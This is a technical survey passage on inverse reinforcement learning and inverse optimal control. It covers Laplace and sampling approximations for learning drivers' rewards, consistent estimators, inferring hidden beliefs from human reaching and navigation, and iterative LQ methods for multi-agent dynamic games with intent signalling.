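Hᵤ and Hₓ hold the second derivatives of the reward with respect to actions and states. J holds the derivatives of every state with respect to every action. D holds the second derivatives of the states with respect to the actions, each multiplied by the derivative of the reward with respect to that state.

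The first two parts have a simple structure. The reward at each time step depends only on the state and action at that step, so Hᵤ and Hₓ consist of small blocks along the diagonal. An action cannot affect earlier states, so J is triangular, and its blocks are products of the A and B matrices from the linearised dynamics. D has no such structure, because steering now can change the effect of braking at any later time. Levine and Koltun drop D, which amounts to linearising the dynamics around the demonstration, since D is zero whenever the dynamics are linear.

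Without D, everything the later steps contribute to the calculation at one step fits into a vector and a matrix whose sizes do not depend on the length of the drive. The algorithm carries these backwards from step to step and then makes one forward pass. Each step takes the same amount of work, so doubling the length of the drive only doubles the time. Levine and Koltun also derive an equivalent algorithm from an LQ problem with different matrices at each time step.

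In their tests, the versions with and without linearised dynamics gave similar results. The tests used simulated arms, a point moving in a plane and a driving simulator, so they do not show how much the dropped term matters for a car near the limit of its tyres' grip.

### When the Hessian has the wrong sign

If the reward curves upwards in some direction at the demonstration, the approximated integral is infinite. With one such direction, |−H| is negative and its logarithm is undefined, but with two, |−H| is positive and the formula returns a meaningless finite number, so the error can go unnoticed.

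The first guess at the reward may put the demonstrations in valleys, although a reward that explains them well will not. Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is minus the identity matrix. They double its weight until the total reward curves downwards in every direction for every demonstration. The dummy feature is not part of the driver's reward, so its weight has to return to zero by the end of the search. Removing it too quickly makes the Hessians nearly singular, so Levine and Koltun solve a sequence of problems with a penalty on the dummy weight, and make the penalty ten times stronger whenever the weight has not fallen.

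### Tests with known rewards

In the first tests, the true reward had a peak in the middle of a plane and four pits around it, with a penalty on the square of each action. The algorithms received 25 bumps on a grid as features. To score each learned reward, Levine and Koltun found the best paths under it from 32 new starting states and measured how far the true reward of these paths fell short of the best possible.

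Some demonstrations were globally optimal. Others were only locally optimal, because they came from improving a random action sequence until no small change helped. The new method converged to the correct policy with both kinds. An earlier maximum-entropy method, which divides states and actions into a grid, did not converge with the locally optimal demonstrations, however many it received.

The next test used a simulated arm with a motor at each joint, where every extra link adds an angle and a velocity to the state. As links were added, computing time grew only moderately and the learned rewards got only slightly worse. The grid method could not handle more than two links. Levine and Koltun also tested a version that replaces the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a flexible model for fitting curves to data. On the two-link arm, only this version could learn the reward from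 the position of the hand alone. When good features were available, it needed more demonstrations than the weighted-sum version.

### Three driving styles

For the driving test, people controlled the accelerator, brakes and steering of a simulated car and gave sixteen 13-second demonstrations of each of three styles. The aggressive driver cut off other cars, the evasive driver drove fast but kept clear of them, and the tailgater followed closely. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and bump-shaped functions covering the front, back and sides of other cars. Levine and Koltun learned a reward for each style with the Gaussian-process version and compared the resulting paths with human drives not used in training. "Close" in the table means within two car lengths.

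| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind a car | Time close in front of a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 kph | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 kph | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 kph | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 kph | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 kph | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 kph | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

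The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned driving. The learned tailgater matches its human counterpart least well, since it was about 15% slower and never got close in front of another car. This may be because a reward for being right behind a car gives little incentive to overtake it.

The statistics are also a lenient test. They are totals and averages over whole drives, and they measure nearly the same things as the features, namely speed and position relative to other cars. A learned driver could match them and still brake or change lanes at the wrong moments.

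### What the approximation does not see

The Laplace approximation accounts only for the peak that contains the demonstration. Suppose a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two peaks of the probability density are equally wide, but the right one is higher by 2 in log-probability. The driver goes left. If the area under the left peak is S, the area under the right peak is e²S, or 7.39S. The approximation divides by S instead of the total area, 8.39S, so the true density at the demonstrated peak is only 0.12 times the approximate value.

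This error differs between hypotheses, so it does not cancel in Bayes' rule. The correct factor is 0.5 for a driver who is indifferent between the two sides, 0.88 for one who prefers the left by 2, and 0.12 for one who prefers the right by 2. Passing on the left is therefore 4.2 times as probable for the indifferent driver as for the one who prefers the right. The Laplace approximation gives all three drivers the same likelihood, so an observer who uses it learns nothing about which side the driver prefers.

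The Laplace approximation leaves out alternatives far from the demonstrated path, which also lets the method learn from locally optimal demonstrations. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. Under an exact likelihood, the route counts as a deliberate choice, so the observer would wrongly conclude that something along it was attractive. The approximation leaves out the other routes, so the observer learns only from how the driver takes the turns. But when a driver did compare the routes, the observer learns nothing from that choice.

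### Sampling the alternatives

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, replace the integral with a sum over sampled trajectories. They object to the Laplace approximation because drives recorded in real traffic need not be close even to a local optimum, especially if the observer does not know which features matter. If f(ξ) is the vector of a trajectory's features and θ the vector of their weights, the likelihood of a recorded drive ξ becomes

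p(ξ) ≈ exp(θᵀf(ξ)) / Σₘ exp(θᵀf(τₘ)),

where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the samples. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the feature vector of the recorded drive minus the average feature vector of the samples, in which each sample counts in proportion to its probability under the current weights. The samples' features never change, so the algorithm can draw the samples once and reuse them throughout training. It needs no Hessian.

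The quality of the estimate depends on the samples. Wu and colleagues first search for collision-free paths that stay near the lane centres and away from obstacles, then smooth them into paths a car can follow. For each path, they compute the fastest speed profile within the car's limits and add variations around it. If two cars are heading for the same point, the sampler produces one group of speed profiles for going first and another for yielding, so the sum covers both peaks, including the one the driver did not choose.

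A planner of this kind also tends to produce many similar trajectories, and each near-duplicate adds to the sum as if it were a separate option. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling so that each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. For cars driving alone, this reduced the average prediction error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For merging cars, it raised the likelihood of the recorded drives but did not reduce the error.

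The sampler builds some of the driver's preferences into the method. Its samples contain no collisions, so the learned reward doesn't need to account for drivers avoiding them.

### A comparison on recorded traffic

Wu and colleagues tested the method on recordings from two American roundabouts in INTERACTION, a public traffic dataset. They used 113 drives by cars that did not interact with others, and 233 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another. They trained it on about two thirds of the drives.

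The four methods compared all assume a noisily optimal driver but treat the integral differently. One was the Laplace method. Another used only the single best trajectory under the current weights, which it had to find again at every training step. The last used neural networks for both the reward and the sampler. The table gives the average distance between predicted and recorded positions. The "new roads" were other merging sites, not included in the training data.

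| Method | Driving alone | Merging | Alone, new roads | Merging, new roads | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 0.74 m | 0.072 m | 5–6 min |
| Laplace | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 0.90 m | 0.16 m | 60–90 min |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 0.89 m | 0.17 m | 1,260–1,800 min |
| Neural networks | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 46.70 m | 4.69 m | 30–40 min |

For cars driving alone on the familiar roundabout, the Laplace method was two centimetres worse than sampling, a small difference compared with the variation between drives. For merging cars its error was about twice as large. This would fit the idea that the missing second peak matters most when drivers choose between going first and yielding, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. Wu and colleagues also found that the Laplace method was sensitive to noise in the recordings and to the choice of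 features, and had numerical problems in the Hessian, all of which could have raised its error. The neural networks did badly at least partly because they had so little data.

The sampling method had a much larger advantage on likelihood. For cars driving alone, the log-likelihood of the recorded drives was −239 with the sampling method's reward and −662 with the Laplace method's. However, Wu and colleagues used trajectories from their own sampler to calculate the likelihoods for every method. The sampling method had also maximised almost the same quantity during training, so the distances are the fairer comparison.

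The learned weights describe an average driver, since Wu and colleagues fitted one reward to everyone in each situation. After they scaled each feature by its largest value in the data, acceleration and braking had the largest weight. With that weight set to 1, departures from the speed limit had a weight of 0.14 for cars driving alone and 0.10 for merging cars. For merging cars, the distance between the cars had a weight of 0.007, and a feature that is large when both cars would be about equally far from the point where their paths cross had a weight of 0.022.

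### Samples that follow the current hypothesis

A fixed set of samples may miss trajectories that score well once the weights change. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise existing sampling methods for producing trajectories too close to the demonstrations. In each round, their algorithm plans the best trajectory under the current weights and adds it to the samples if it is closer to the demonstrations than before. This requires some planning again, but the new samples show how people would move if the current weights were right.

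They applied it to recordings of 15 people reaching for a bar, with cost weights that could change during the movement. When they fitted a cost to each person and starting posture, the average error in the joint angles was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 degrees for an earlier analysis with constant weights. Some of that gain may come from the additional weights rather than the sampling. For a single cost shared by all 15 people, Mehrdad and colleagues report an error 27% lower than the earlier analysis, but the errors they list for the five starting postures imply a reduction of only about 20%.

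### Checking every alternative

None of these methods guarantees that more data will lead to the right cost. A Gaussian fitted to one peak misses the other no matter how many drives the observer records, and a sampler may always leave out the same options. Some estimators for nonlinear systems do have such guarantees, and they start from a condition for optimality instead of a likelihood.

Let c(x, u) be a candidate cost, V(x) a candidate for the cost-to-go, and α a discount factor between zero and one. Define the gap

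ψ(x, u) = c(x, u) + α E[V(x′)] − V(x),

where x′ is the next state and E is the average over the noise in the dynamics. If the gap is never negative and is zero for every action that the agent takes, the agent is optimal for c. An observer can therefore search for c and V together, without planning under each hypothesis.

For the agent pushing a point along a line, with V(x) = 1.618x² and no discounting, the gap is 2.618(u + 0.618x)², which is zero exactly when the agent follows its rule. The alternative cost that fits the same behaviour gives the same gap when V = 0, so the behaviour cannot distinguish the two costs unless the candidate costs exclude products of state and action.

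In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for continuous states and actions. A computer cannot check the condition on the gap at infinitely many points, so they check it at randomly chosen ones and calculate how many are needed for a given accuracy. They also bound the error from using a finite number of demonstrations and from using a simulator in place of known dynamics. Their analysis assumes that the costs and dynamics change smoothly, without jumps.

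Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, enforce the condition everywhere. Their estimator chooses the feature weights and V to minimise the average gap over the observed states and actions, while keeping the gap non-negative for all states and actions. It also requires the gap to add up to at least one over the whole space. Without that requirement, a constant cost would be a perfect solution, since every behaviour is optimal under it.

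The gap depends linearly on the weights and on V, so the problem is convex and has no local minima where a search could get stuck. To make the problem finite, Wang and colleagues restrict V and the gap to polynomials. They keep the gap nonnegative by writing it as a combination of squared polynomials and factors that are positive within the allowed range of states and actions. Standard algorithms can search for such combinations efficiently.

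### What the guarantees cover

Wang and colleagues prove that the average gap goes to zero as the number of demonstrations and the degree of the polynomials grow. In the limit, the observed behaviour is optimal for the estimated cost. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if no cost in the family explains the behaviour except the true cost and rescaled versions of it. They leave the question of when this condition holds to future research.

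The proof assumes that the observer knows the dynamics and the features, that the demonstrations can start from any allowed state, and that the agent is exactly optimal. The dynamics must also be noisy in such a way that a small change in the state or action only slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. A deterministic system does not meet this condition, because even a slight change in its next state moves all the probability to a new point.

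In tests on a linear system, the estimator recovered the weights of 400 random cost functions with errors concentrated near zero. On a heater that loses warmth by radiation, errors shrank as the polynomial degree rose. The third test used an inverted pendulum, which was deterministic, so the proof did not apply to it. The error still levelled off after about 100 recorded steps, at about 5% with lower-degree polynomials and 2% with higher-degree ones.

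Wang and colleagues also compared a controller that used the learned pendulum cost with behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to copy the expert's actions. The training data came from a pendulum whose gravity and control terms were 5% stronger than the observer assumed, and the test started outside the range of training states. The controller performed better than the cloned network.

In *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) extend the proof to deterministic dynamics and to noisy measurements of the states and actions. The estimator uses only averages of powers and products of the data, such as the average squared speed. If the measurement noise has mean zero and a known variance, the average of the squared measurements exceeds the true average square by that variance, so the observer can subtract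 it. Similar corrections work for higher powers. The known dynamics give further equations that link the averages at one step to those at the next, and a weighted least-squares fit combines all the equations.

On a linear system with 256 noisy trajectories per trial, the errors in the two state weights had standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012, with the whole weight vector scaled to length one. On the heater, the average error fell to about 0.02 with 512 trajectories at all three noise levels tested. More data did not reduce it much further, but higher-degree polynomials did. Wang and colleagues say the estimator converges to the true cost. They prove, as in the earlier theorem, that the gap vanishes, so this holds only if the cost is identifiable.

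These guarantees would be hard to apply to drivers. The 2026 estimator corrects for measurement errors, but the driver must still be exactly optimal. The condition on the gap also compares each action with every alternative, so the skilled driver on a poor route would violate it under the true cost. The number of variables is another obstacle, since the tested systems had at most two state variables. In the pendulum test with the 2% error, the polynomial for the gap had 286 coefficients. At the same degree, a car with four state variables and two controls would need 8,008, and adding a second car's four state variables would raise the number to 184,756.

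## Human reaching and navigation when beliefs are hidden

The methods for learning drivers' cost functions assume that the agent sees the state and that the observer can measure the actions. Neither assumption holds when someone reaches for a cup. A camera records where the hand goes, but not the commands to the muscles or the person's estimate of where the hand is. If the hand keeps stopping short, the person may be saving effort or may see poorly.

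### Why the current position is not enough

A sequence of states is Markovian if the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. In the one-dimensional example, positions are Markovian when the agent sees the point's exact position, because that position determines the average push. They are not Markovian for an LQG agent, because its push depends on an estimate of the position built up from all its earlier measurements. The observer never sees those measurements, but earlier positions give clues about them.

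In the one-dimensional LQG example, the gain and the filter's correction are both 0.618. If x is the position, b the agent's estimate of it, v the disturbance and w the measurement error, each with variance 1, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.618bₜ + vₜ,
bₜ₊₁ = 0.618xₜ − 0.236bₜ + 0.618wₜ.

The pair (x, b) is Markovian, even though x alone is not. The observer can therefore keep a probability distribution over b, which is a belief about the agent's belief, and update it in three operations per time step:

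1. Predict the next x and the next b together, from the current x and the distribution over the current b.
2. Take the predicted distribution of the next x alone. Its density at the position that the observer then sees is the likelihood of that step.
3. Use the new position to correct the prediction of b.

Suppose the observer's initial distribution over b has its mean at the true position and a variance of 1. If the point starts at 1 and is still at 1 a step later, the observer's mean for b becomes 0.45, because the agent expected its push to work and does not know about the disturbance that cancelled it. The expected next push is −0.28. If the point instead starts at 3 and moves to 1, the mean for b is 1.13 and the expected push is −0.70. A model that used only the current position would predict the same push in both cases.

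Multiplying the step likelihoods gives the likelihood of the whole movement. For an LQG agent, all the distributions are Gaussian, so this calculation is exact.

### Noise that grows with the signal

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, keep the linear dynamics and quadratic costs but let motor and sensory noise grow with the size of the signal. In one dimension, a push u now moves the point by u(1 + cε), where ε is a standard Gaussian variable and c sets the strength of the noise.

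This breaks the separation principle, because the best gain now depends on the noise and the best filter depends on the gain. Schultheis and colleagues use an earlier method of Todorov's that improves the gain and the filter in turn. The observer's calculation is also no longer exact, since the product of the two Gaussian variables ε and b is not Gaussian. They replace the resulting distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which is called moment matching. If c is 0.5, the gain stays at 0.618, and the observer's distribution over b has mean m and variance s, then the new noise adds 0.25 × 0.382 × (m² + s) to the variance of the next position. With s = 1, that is 0.19 for m = 1 and 0.95 for m = 3.

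They tested the method on a simulated single-joint arm with unknown cost weights on effort, final velocity and final acceleration. The observer knew the dynamics and the noise. With 100 simulated reaches, the logarithms of the estimated weights had a root-mean-square error of about 0.027. A standard LQG model without the signal-dependent noise had an error of 1.766. Giving that model constant noise of the correct average size, which an experimenter would not normally know, reduced its error only to 0.702. If these are natural logarithms, the errors correspond to factors of about 1.03, 5.8 and 2.0. The approximate likelihood with the right kind of noise thus gave much better estimates than the LQG likelihoods, even though those were exact for their own model.

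The observer can also recover the agent's belief. In a simulated reach, Schultheis and colleagues used only noisy recordings of position to reconstruct the agent's estimates of its position, velocity and acceleration quite accurately. They also fitted the model to a rhesus monkey's recorded reaches and found weights that produce similar movements in simulation. Nobody knows the monkey's true weights, so this similarity doesn't show that the fitted weights are right.

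### Extending the calculation to nonlinear systems

A two-joint arm is nonlinear because the position of the hand depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles. Straub and colleagues extended the observer's calculation to such systems. A hypothesis in their method can include cost weights, the strength of the motor noise and the strength of the sensory noise. Its likelihood takes five steps:

1. At each time step, find the command that would have brought a noiseless system closest to the next recorded state. These estimated commands only help to choose the points for the linearisation and do not count as data.
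2. Linearise the dynamics and make the cost quadratic along the recorded movement. One backward pass then gives the agent's policy, to which the observer can add the randomness of a noisily optimal agent.
3. Calculate the corrections of an extended Kalman filter along the same path. They determine how the agent updates its belief.
4. Insert the policy and the filter into the dynamics. The result is a single function g that gives the next state and the next belief from the current ones and the noise.
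5. Go forward through the recording with the same three operations as before, linearising g at each step around the recorded state xₜ and the observer's mean μₜ for the agent's belief.

In the last step, the prediction for the next state and belief is a Gaussian with mean g(xₜ, μₜ, 0) and covariance

J_b Σₜ J_bᵀ + J_v J_vᵀ + J_w J_wᵀ + J_ξ J_ξᵀ.

Σₜ is the observer's covariance for the agent's belief. The matrices J contain the derivatives of g with respect to the belief b, the motor noise v, the sensory noise w and the random part ξ of the policy. Software can differentiate the whole calculation, so the observer can use gradient ascent to search for the best hypothesis.

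Straub and colleagues skip the repetitions of the iterative LQ method by using the recorded movement as the trajectory, much as Levine and Koltun do with a demonstration. This only works if the observer has recorded the full state. Otherwise the planner has to run until it converges. On the reaching task, both approaches gave similar estimates. The full planner took 103 or 243 seconds on average, depending on how they calculated the gradient, and the shortcut took 129 seconds.

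The linearisation also drops part of the signal-dependent noise. In the one-dimensional example, it gives a contribution of 0.25 × 0.382 × m², without the s that moment matching includes. This is half the correct value when m = 1 and s = 1, and zero when m = 0, even though the agent will probably still push in that case because its estimate is not exactly zero.

### Accuracy on four simulated tasks

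Straub and colleagues tested the method only on simulated agents, whose true parameters they knew. For each task they drew 100 sets of parameters and simulated 50 movements per set. The unknowns included the weights on effort and final velocity and the strength of the motor noise. In reaching and navigation, the strength of the sensory noise was also unknown.

The baseline was a noisily optimal agent that sees the state perfectly. It used the same linearisation and estimated commands. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, and the average computing time of the new method on one processor core.

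| Task | What the agent does | New method | Baseline | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Moves a two-joint arm to a target | 0.11 | 0.93 | 140 s |
| Pendulum | Swings a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 | 31 s |
| Navigation | Walks to a target, with noisy measurements of its distance and direction | 0.31 | 1.99 | 64 s |
| Cart-pole | Moves a cart sideways while balancing a pole on it | 0.41 | 3.82 | 115 s |

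In those three tasks, the baseline's median errors were about 2 or higher. An underestimate of a positive number cannot be off by more than 100%, so at least half of the baseline's estimates were about three times the true value or more. The missing commands were only part of the problem, since the baseline still estimated the noise poorly when Straub and colleagues supplied the true commands.

The reaching and navigation tests also show how well an observer can distinguish poor perception from a high penalty on effort. In an LQG problem, a higher effort penalty lowers the gain, so the agent corrects every error more weakly. Noisier perception leaves the gain unchanged, but the agent reacts later and sometimes corrects nonexistent errors, which adds scatter to its movements. The new method estimated both quantities from the same recordings. Its typical errors across all parameters were 11%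 in reaching and 31% in navigation.

The cart-pole results are much less accurate, with half the estimates off by more than 41%. The cause is unclear because the limited number of movements, the estimated commands and the linearisation could all contribute. Straub and colleagues did not isolate the error from linearisation, which would require comparing their likelihood with a more exact one, for example from many simulated beliefs. They also chose tasks that planners based on linearisation solve well, and say that the method probably won't work directly on others.

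They expect inaccurate results if the agent's belief has several peaks, as when someone thinks a target is in one of two places. They suggest representing such beliefs with samples instead of a Gaussian. The method also needs formulas for the dynamics and the noise. With many unknown parameters, the search could get stuck, or several hypotheses could fit the data equally well.

### Poor eyesight or a liking for the light

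In the light-dark task, an agent has to finish at a target p in a plane, but can locate itself well only near a light at horizontal position 5. The standard deviation of its position measurements is σ times its horizontal distance from the light. With σ = 0.2, it is 1 at a distance of five units and 0.1 at half a unit. The agent minimises the expected value of

‖x_T − p‖² + Σₜ [½‖uₜ‖² + c(x₁,ₜ − 5)²],

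where T is the last time step, x₁ is the horizontal position and c measures how much the agent likes to be near the light for its own sake. An agent might therefore go to the light first either because it needs to see or because it likes being there. The weight on effort is fixed at one half, so this task doesn't test whether an observer can tell poor eyesight from a dislike of effort.

Li and Todorov's planner accounts for the agent's expected uncertainty, so the agent makes the detour even when c is zero. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of such an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2. Their method recovered the target and gave estimates close to the true c and σ. The baseline also recovered the target, but it got σ wrong and attributed the detour to a preference for the lit side of the room.

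The scatter of the paths can help distinguish the two explanations. An agent with poor eyesight misjudges its position in the dark, and the errors show up in its movements. A sharp-sighted agent that likes the light makes the same detour with less scatter. In the simulations, agents that skipped the light finished further from the target on average than those that went there first.

The results were less clear-cut in a broader test, where Straub and colleagues drew 100 random sets of parameters, with c between 0.01 and 1, and simulated 50 trajectories for each. Their method estimated σ fairly accurately, while the baseline did not. But both methods estimated c about equally well, and the baseline estimated the target more accurately. Ignoring the agent's poor eyesight therefore did not always distort estimates of its preferences.

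A person may also dislike being uncertain. *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions of spatial uncertainties* (2024) uses a cost function with separate penalties for uncertainty about one's own position and about the locations of goals and landmarks. Someone with this kind of cost function would go to the light even if accuracy at the target did not matter. The cost function in the light-dark task has no penalty for uncertainty itself, so the observer would have to attribute the detour to σ or c.

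### A network instead of a linearised plan

In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) avoid linearising the agent's plan by training one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the long-run reward. Both networks take the agent's belief and the parameters of a hypothesis as inputs. Each training episode uses new parameters, so the networks learn a policy for the whole range of hypotheses. The observer can then try a new hypothesis without planning again, as long as it lies within the range covered in training.

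One simulation reproduces an existing neuroscience task in which an animal has to catch a "firefly" in virtual reality. The firefly blinks and disappears, and the agent has to steer to where it was. The ground has no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position from the apparent motion of the ground. It gets a reward only if it stops close enough to the target, an all-or-nothing condition that a quadratic cost represents poorly.

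The method still uses some linearisation, because it computes the agent's belief with an extended Kalman filter. Kwon and colleagues checked this choice with particle filters, which represent a belief by many samples, and found the Gaussian approximation reasonable for this task.

To infer the parameters, the method repeatedly samples 50 possible histories of what the agent saw and believed, then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions and the sampled measurements more probable. The parameters can include mistaken beliefs about how the world works, like those of the people operating Tian and colleagues' robot arm, but here the mistakes do not change over time.

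With 500 simulated trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. Kwon and colleagues did not compare their method with others because they knew of none that inferred both rewards and beliefs with continuous states and actions. Straub and colleagues' later method can do without the recorded actions that Kwon and colleagues' method needs, but it depends on a linearised plan. Recording actions is easy in virtual reality, where the agent controls its speed and turning directly, but much harder for muscles. Straub and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether a network's planning errors are smaller than linearisation's.

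### What human movements add

Some experimenters measure how well people see by having them follow a moving target. The usual analysis overestimates a person's perceptual threshold, the smallest difference they can perceive, because it treats variability in their movements as poor perception. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, model the movement as well, and use previously published data to estimate people's thresholds together with their movement variability, costs and beliefs about how the target moves. The estimated thresholds can be checked against traditional experiments that measure them separately, a check that was missing for the monkey's cost weights.

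*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people act optimally. Its model is still linear and Gaussian, but the method estimates the gains directly instead of deriving them from a cost function. It also allows for noise in the person's calculations. Errors on simulated agents were below 5%, and fitting data from several people took less than five minutes on a laptop.

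In the human tracking data, the control gain fell as the target became harder to see. An observer who assumed LQG might conclude that people had become less willing to make an effort. The 2026 model explains the change better, as a rise in both sensory and internal noise. But because the model has no cost function, its gains alone cannot predict how people would adjust to a new task.

Other work on reaching leaves out hidden beliefs. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) fits recorded pointing movements with seven candidate costs whose weights change during the movement. With eight segments per movement, the average joint angle error was 5.6 degrees, compared with 10.4 degrees for constant weights. But some of the changes in the weights could reflect changes in what the person perceived.

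*Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2025) points out that researchers usually choose quadratic costs and Gaussian distributions because they are mathematically convenient, but that these may not describe people correctly. In *Bayesian inference of perceptual uncertainty, behavioral costs, and prior beliefs for continuous perception-action tasks*, the same researchers use neural networks to approximate models of perception and action that have no closed-form solution.

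Models that treat joint torques as the commands, such as Straub and colleagues' arm model, also leave out a common human strategy: tensing opposing muscles at the same time, which stiffens a joint without moving it. This takes effort, but it protects against disturbances that the person would notice too late to correct. Berret and Jean (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, include this strategy by planning the muscle commands and the expected uncertainty together. They approximate how the mean and covariance of the state change over time, but keep the nonlinear dynamics of the mean. For an arm with six muscles and 12 state variables, this gives a deterministic problem with 168 variables.

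When a force field pushed the simulated arm off course without visual feedback, the arm tensed its muscles the most and relied less on feedback. As in the tracking data, the feedback gain fell without any change in the costs. Berret and Jean can bound the error of their approximation when the cost is quadratic, but not when they must also approximate the cost. They also assume that disturbances are small and that each distribution has a single peak. They propose using the framework to identify people's cost functions, but so far they have used it only to predict movements from known costs.

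## Three vehicles and a driver who signals a target lane

A driver leading two automated vehicles to a new lane has reason to care how they interpret the car's movements, because they can follow better if they know which lane the driver wants. In *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) study agents that choose their actions partly to influence other agents' estimates of their goals. The researchers use LQ approximation twice, first to work out how everyone would act for each possible goal, and then to plan the signalling.

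### LQ games and feedback Nash equilibria

When several agents act on the same system, the best action for each depends on what the others do. In an LQ game with N agents, the state follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁u₁,ₜ + … + B_N u_N,ₜ,

and agent i pays xᵀQᵢx + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ at each step. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can lower its own cost by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each policy reacts to the current state, and the policies remain in equilibrium from any state the game might reach. Each agent therefore allows for how the others would respond if it changed the state.

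The solution again works backwards through time. If agent i's cost-to-go from the next step is xᵀPᵢx, its gain Kᵢ satisfies

RᵢKᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢ(B₁K₁ + … + B_N K_N) = BᵢᵀPᵢA.

Every agent has such an equation, and each equation contains every agent's gains, so the equations have to be solved together. They are linear in the gains, so this is a routine calculation. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) notes that a finite-horizon game has a unique feedback Nash equilibrium exactly when these equations have a unique solution at every step. No known condition on the matrices guarantees this.

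For example, suppose two agents push the same point towards zero, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u₁,ₜ + u₂,ₜ, and each agent's cost per step is x² plus the square of its own push. Over a long horizon, each agent's gain settles at 0.355, so together they remove 71% of the distance per step. They would remove 83% if they minimised the sum of their costs, but in the game each agent leaves some of the pushing to the other.

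### Solving nonlinear games by repeated approximation

Traffic is not an LQ game, because a car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and a penalty for coming too close to another car is not quadratic. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) extends the iterative LQ method to such games. As in the single-agent method, each iteration begins by simulating a trajectory and making an LQ approximation around it, but each player now has its own quadratic cost. Solving the resulting LQ game gives all the players' corrections δuᵢ = lᵢ + Lᵢ δx together. The algorithm then adopts the gains Lᵢ but applies only a fraction η of each change lᵢ.

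With η = 1 the algorithm often diverges, because the new trajectory leaves the region where the approximation holds. The single-agent method can shorten a step until the total cost falls. In a game, this test does not work because the same step may lower one player's cost and raise another's. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues typically fixed η at a small value such as 0.01. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) applies the same method to drivers and searches for a suitable η in each iteration.

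The computation per iteration grows with the cube of both the number of state variables and the number of players. For a game with two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, which had 14 state variables, each iteration took under 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop, and the whole solution took under 0.25 seconds. In a test with a wheeled robot and two people crossing a room, the robot solved a new ten-second game every quarter of a second. It started from the previous solution and needed less than 50 milliseconds each time.

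In general, the method is not guaranteed to converge. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested it on three simulated people changing places in a narrow hallway, using 500 random starting strategies. They replaced six runs that failed to converge. All but five of the others ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In those five, people passed within half a metre of each other, although the cost function penalised any distance under one metre.

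Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, then tested 324 combinations of two solver settings in an intersection scenario. The settings were the initial step size and the limit on how far a trajectory may move per iteration. The original solver was sensitive to both. A version that rewrites the cars' motion in coordinates where it is exactly linear converged much more reliably.

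Even when the solver converges, the result may not be an equilibrium of the original game. It is an equilibrium of the last LQ approximation, which leaves out some of the ways one player's actions affect another's costs. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, show that the exact conditions contain nested derivatives of the players' policies, which soon become intractable. They solve simplified conditions instead and call the results quasi-Nash equilibria. Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico (2026), in *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games*, offer very fast solvers for vehicle platoons and intersections. These solvers are guaranteed to converge from a good enough starting point, but only for games that are LQ apart from their constraints.

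### One informed agent and several learners

In Li and colleagues' games, player 1 knows its own intent θ*, such as a target lane, and everyone's costs. The other players are learners, who know everything except θ* and each have an estimate θ̂ of it. Each learner computes the feedback Nash equilibrium of the game in which its estimate is correct, and plays its own part in that equilibrium. It then compares player 1's actions with those the equilibrium prescribes for player 1.

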